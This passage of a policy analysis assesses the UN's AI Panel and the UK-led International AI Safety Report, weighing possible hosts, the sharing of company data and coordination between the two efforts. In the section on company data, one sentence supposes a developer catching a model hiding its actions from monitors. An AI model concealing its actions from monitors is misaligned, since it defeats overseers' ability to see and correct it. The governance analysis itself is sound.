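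The Panel's independence is less secure than it looks from its mandate. In July, Tucker and colleagues pointed out that the Panel had named its donors without giving amounts or conditions, and had not published its members' declarations of interest. They said this was not evidence of capture. The resolution requires members to disclose conflicts but does not require anyone to publish the disclosures. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. Publishing the declarations would take little effort and would be worthwhile, because a panel without government approval has little to rely on besides its scientific reputation.

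One preliminary report cannot show whether governments will accept findings they had no part in negotiating. The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, five days after publication, and the UN presented the report as a common scientific starting point for it. But the resolution required only a summary by the Dialogue's two co-chairs, and no government had to endorse a finding or give anything up because of one. Nobody has tried an assessment on the IPCC model for AI, so it is also unknown how one would have fared.

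A harder test will come in May 2027, when the Panel's next annual report will inform the second Dialogue in New York, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. The Dialogue's co-chairs must hold consultations in which governments try to agree on priorities for international AI governance. If delegations base their arguments on the Panel's findings in those consultations, the UN will have gained much of what the paper wanted from a negotiated text. If they dispute or ignore the findings, the case for involving governments earlier will look stronger. The General Assembly can then reconsider the Panel's terms, including whether it continues, during the session that begins in September 2027.

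## Who should run the independent report, and how to link it to the UN

The paper's second recommendation is to continue the UK-led report and give it a permanent host. Pouget and colleagues want it published at least once a year and limited to the risks of advanced AI. An international group of independent academics would control the text, and governments would do little more than endorse the list of questions. Because governments would not edit the text, the writers could attempt forecasts and scenarios, which are easy to politicise.

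The authors wanted a host with a lasting mandate and long-term funding to take over from the UK, and thought it would probably have to be an international organisation.

### Four criteria and three candidates

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* sets out four criteria for judging possible hosts. A host is competent if it has the resources, connections, expertise and experience for the work. It is independent if it can draw on several governments and companies without any of them capturing it. It is robust if political and commercial disputes involving the host, its members or its funders don't distort its work. It is globally inclusive if a broad range of countries take part, including at least those that do most to develop and deploy advanced AI, which in practice means the United States and China.

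Independence and robustness are easy to confuse. The host would lack independence if one company could decide what the report said about its products. If two member states stopped paying because of a trade dispute, the problem would be robustness, even though nobody had changed the report.

Pouget and colleagues apply the criteria to the network that national AI safety institutes (AISIs) were then forming, to the OECD, and to the International Science Council (ISC), a nongovernmental body that coordinates scientific organisations around the world.

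| | Competence | Independence | Robustness | Global inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI network | Uncertain: young institutes, no settled structure | Mixed: governments fund the institutes | Strong: small membership, technical focus | Weak: few countries, mostly wealthy |
| OECD | Strong: long record of yearly expert reports | Mixed: 38 governments decide by consensus | Mixed: members already differ on advanced AI | Mixed: some outreach, but China is not a member |
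| ISC | Uncertain: would need outside money | Strong: not a government body | Mixed: depends on who funds it | Strong: wide and diverse membership |

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* describes its ratings as relative to one another and as initial indications for a more detailed analysis. It doesn't weight the criteria or rank the candidates overall, but it calls the OECD "arguably a more reliable choice" than the network, because the OECD already publishes technical reports every year and was testing a system for AI companies to report on their safety practices. The ISC has more strong ratings than either rival, but it usually raises money project by project, and the paper expresses doubt that it could deal with AI companies from as strong a position as a government body.

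The ratings don't quite follow the paper's minimum for inclusiveness. China belonged to neither the network nor the OECD, yet both stayed on the list. The best defence of keeping them is that a host can invite non-member countries, as the UK had already done with the 2024 interim report, to which China nominated an adviser.

### Two more editions from the UK

No international organisation has taken over the report, and the UK has run two full editions since the paper appeared.

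The first edition came out in January 2025, in time for the Paris summit, with a secretariat at the UK's AI Safety Institute, according to the UK government. The second followed in February 2026, shortly before a summit in India. The team found a yearly schedule too slow, so it published two shorter updates in between, in October and November 2025. In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier.

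The UK still runs the report. According to a press release for the 2026 edition, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the UK government commissioned it and the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) provided the secretariat. The report's front matter lists nine secretariat staff from that institute and five from Mila, the Quebec AI research institute that Bengio founded. The second update in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) series names the same two institutes. The British Crown owns the copyright. The front matter doesn't give a budget or list donors, so it is hard to tell how much of the cost the UK bears.

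The report's editorial control is close to what the paper proposed. Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the report, the writers had full discretion over its content, and government-nominated advisers gave only technical feedback. The writers also used their freedom as the paper's authors had hoped. With research from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, they included more specific scenarios and forecasts than the previous edition.

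Participation has changed in a way that the 2024 paper did not predict. Representatives of 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU advised on the 2026 edition, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* page on Bengio's website. The list includes China but not the United States. The US government took part in the 2025 edition through its Commerce Department. Bengio confirmed that it commented on earlier drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to back the final version. It is unclear whether the US objected to the content or was simply pulling out of international agreements.

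The report still kept most of its American expertise. Several of its writers work at US universities, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed a draft. China's government, by contrast, nominated an adviser, and two professors at Tsinghua University served as senior advisers, but none of the 18 companies that Bengio and colleagues list as reviewers is a Chinese AI developer. This leaves a real gap in the report's contact with industry, because companies in the US and China develop almost all leading general-purpose models, according to the United Nations report.

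The UK has therefore carried out about half of the recommendation. It has kept the report regular and scientifically independent, but the report has no permanent host, and its dates follow summits that different governments volunteer to hold. By early December 2026, no one had publicly announced a third edition or a new host. Work may well be under way, since planning for the 2026 edition began a year before publication. British politicians also have some reason to keep the report. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report on AI safety, described the UK's international leadership as "a window of opportunity". But a report that one government commissions edition by edition can end when that government loses interest, which a permanent host was supposed to prevent.

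### The candidates since 2024

The AISI network did form, with ten initial members. In a joint mission statement published by the US Department of Commerce, they described it as a forum for technical experts and said they aimed for a common technical understanding of AI risks. That aim fits the independent report well, but a forum may not be able to do the work of a secretariat, so the "uncertain" rating for competence still seems right.

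The network's "strong" rating for robustness now looks too generous. Pouget and colleagues reasoned that a small group of friendly countries with a technical focus was unlikely to disagree dramatically. Since then the US, a founding member, has declined to back the report the network would host. It has also renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The last two years have strengthened the case that the OECD is competent to host the report. It contributed forecasting research to the 2026 edition and nominated an adviser, and the UN Panel cites its database of AI incidents. But the US is also an OECD member, and the organisation generally works by consensus. If the OECD hosted the report, the US government could obstruct the budget or the mandate as well as withhold its support, so robustness probably deserves a lower rating than "mixed".

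There is little reason to change the ISC's ratings. Its distance from governments matters more than it did in 2024, because relations between the US and China have worsened. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the split across that summer's meetings, and China has proposed its own World AI Cooperation Organization. The ISC's main problem is still funding. It also has less recent experience with this particular report than its rivals, since it is not among the organisations that Bengio and colleagues thank for reviewing the 2026 edition.

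The UN Panel's staff list supports the doubts raised in the 2024 paper about making the UN the host. The UN report names three people who helped edit and draft it, all from the UN's university, and nine rapporteurs from UN agencies and departments. The independent report has 14 secretariat staff, most of them at an institute that tests AI models, and more than 30 writers. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Panel's 40 members are experts who write much of the text themselves. Still, a UN host would need to hire or borrow a lot of technical staff.

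If the UK wanted to hand over the report today, the most promising arrangement might combine several candidates. The ISC could be the formal host, though it may not want the job. Several governments and foundations could pay, and the UK's institute and Mila could lend the staff who already know the work. Pouget and colleagues also suggest mixed funding for the ISC, so that no single funder could put the project at risk.

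Events since 2024 also suggest that the choice of host matters less for inclusiveness than the paper implies. The US left even though the host hadn't changed, and no host could have kept the current administration from leaving. A neutral host might still make it easier for a future US administration to return.

### Getting data out of companies

AI companies keep much of the best evidence to themselves, which would be a problem for any host. Pouget and colleagues propose trusted intermediaries, which could be public agencies or nonprofit coalitions set up by industry. Companies would give their confidential data to an intermediary, which would filter, anonymise and combine it before passing the result to scientists. If all companies reported through the same channel, their figures would also be easier to compare.

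Governments could require honest reporting, or encourage it through safe harbour rules, which protect a company from some legal consequences when it discloses a problem. The authors think AISIs are well placed to be intermediaries, though companies may be more guarded with one that also regulates them, such as the EU's AI Office. Their evidence that companies would cooperate is thin. They mention one workshop participant who reported "meaningful interest from industry".

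Anonymity would be harder to provide than the proposal suggests, because so few companies train frontier models. If an intermediary announced that one of five developers had caught a model hiding its actions from monitors, journalists and competitors would soon narrow down the list, and the company would know this before deciding what to hand over. A legal duty to report would probably get companies to disclose more of their most sensitive findings than a promise of confidentiality would.

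Nobody has built such a channel for the independent report. Bengio and colleagues mention no way to receive confidential data in their account of how they produced the 2026 edition. The company evidence they used, such as security analyses of real cyberattacks, was largely what the companies had chosen to publish. A company that reviews a draft can correct mistakes, but it decides how much to reveal when it does so.

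The need has since grown. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that leading developers have begun to restrict the release of models that exceed the companies' own risk thresholds. Independent researchers may then be unable to test the systems that matter most. The Panel calls for regular exchanges between developers, governments and scientists. It finds the existing venues "thematic, partial and ad hoc" and suggests the UN as one possible place for a permanent one. In a Panel press release, member Qinghua Lu pointed to aviation and medicine, which already use incident reporting and independent scrutiny.

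Even the UK's institute has limited leverage. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says the country's approach lacks statutory powers to access models, mandatory incident reporting and independent checks on companies' safety claims. Without access powers, the institute can pass on only what companies agree to show it.

### Linking the reports without tying them together

The third recommendation is to coordinate the independent report with the UN's assessment while keeping each able to function alone. The UN would gain technical depth, and the independent report would gain political weight. Pouget and colleagues warn that having to wait for a UN decision before publication would slow the independent report, and that pressure to make the findings match would threaten its independence. They also warn that if the UN relied on the independent report as its only source on advanced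 AI, countries that had no part in writing it might reject the UN's conclusions too.

As the main link to the UN, the paper suggests a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement that is usually not legally binding. In it, the UN would publicly request the yearly report as an input to its own work, and the two sides would agree on how the UN would use the findings and on the scope of each report. They could also give each other observer status, hold regular meetings, run joint events at the AI summits, and share advisers, experts or staff.

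A report can also influence the UN without any agreement between them. The paper's example is the Stern Review, a study of the economics of climate change that the UK government commissioned and published in 2006. It was good and relevant enough for the UN to draw on it widely, which made both the review and the UN's own reports more credible. This is an encouraging precedent for the AI report, which the UK also commissioned, but the Stern Review was a single publication. It needed no permanent host, and nobody had to coordinate later editions with a UN body that was writing about the same subject every year.

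So far, the two AI reports are linked much as the Stern Review was to the UN, except that many people are involved in both. There is no public sign of a memorandum or other formal agreement between them. The UN nominates one of the advisers to Bengio's report, and two of the report's senior advisers, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, are also members of the UN Panel. Bengio helps to lead both the report and the Panel.

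The UN Panel's citations suggest that it is far from the overreliance on the independent report that *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* warns about. The report's 2026 edition appears twice in the Panel's bibliography of 386 entries. The Panel cites it on the role of new training techniques in recent progress, the weakness of current governance instruments, and the risk that people will misuse openly released models.

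The influence of a shared leader is harder to measure. Both executive summaries describe an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers must either act before the evidence is clear or wait until it may be too late. The idea is reasonable, and the UN Panel's other 39 members may have agreed with it for their own reasons. But readers can't tell whether the two groups of scientists arrived at it separately or their shared leader brought it from the first group to the second.

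Bengio has less power on the UN Panel than over the independent report. The Panel's 40 members must broadly agree on its text, and most of them had no visible role in the other report, so he is unlikely to be able to turn the UN report into a copy of his own. Panel members must also promise not to take instructions from any government on their UN work. Chairing a report that the UK commissions doesn't break that promise, especially as the UK does not control the text, but a government that distrusted the UK could still use the connection to question both reports.

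Sharing a chair removes some of the protection that separate bodies were meant to provide, because trouble at one could spread to the other. Ahmed reported conflicts of interest at the UN Panel. These need not involve the independent report, but critics could easily use the shared chair to connect them to it.

For now, the arrangement seems more useful than harmful. The UN Panel had little time to write its first report, and it helped to have a co-chair who had already led three assessments, counting the 2024 interim report. The paper recommends sharing experts alongside a formal agreement, but at present the shared experts are a substitute for one. If Bengio left either post, most of the coordination between the leaders of the two efforts could end.

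The division of subjects is already becoming less clear, since the UN Panel's September brief was about loss of control, which has its own section in the 2026 independent report. Two groups may well learn more than one about such an uncertain question, but a finance ministry could reasonably ask why it should pay for both.

The independent report and the UN Panel could settle much of their relationship in a memorandum, with little effort. An independent edition in February 2027 could supply recent evidence for the UN's next annual report, which is due in time for the Global Dialogue that May. They could agree on those dates without making either publication wait for the other, and decide who responds first when something goes wrong at an AI company. They could also agree to have different chairs once Bengio's current term on the UN Panel ends, and to keep the overlap among advisers, where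 it carries less risk.
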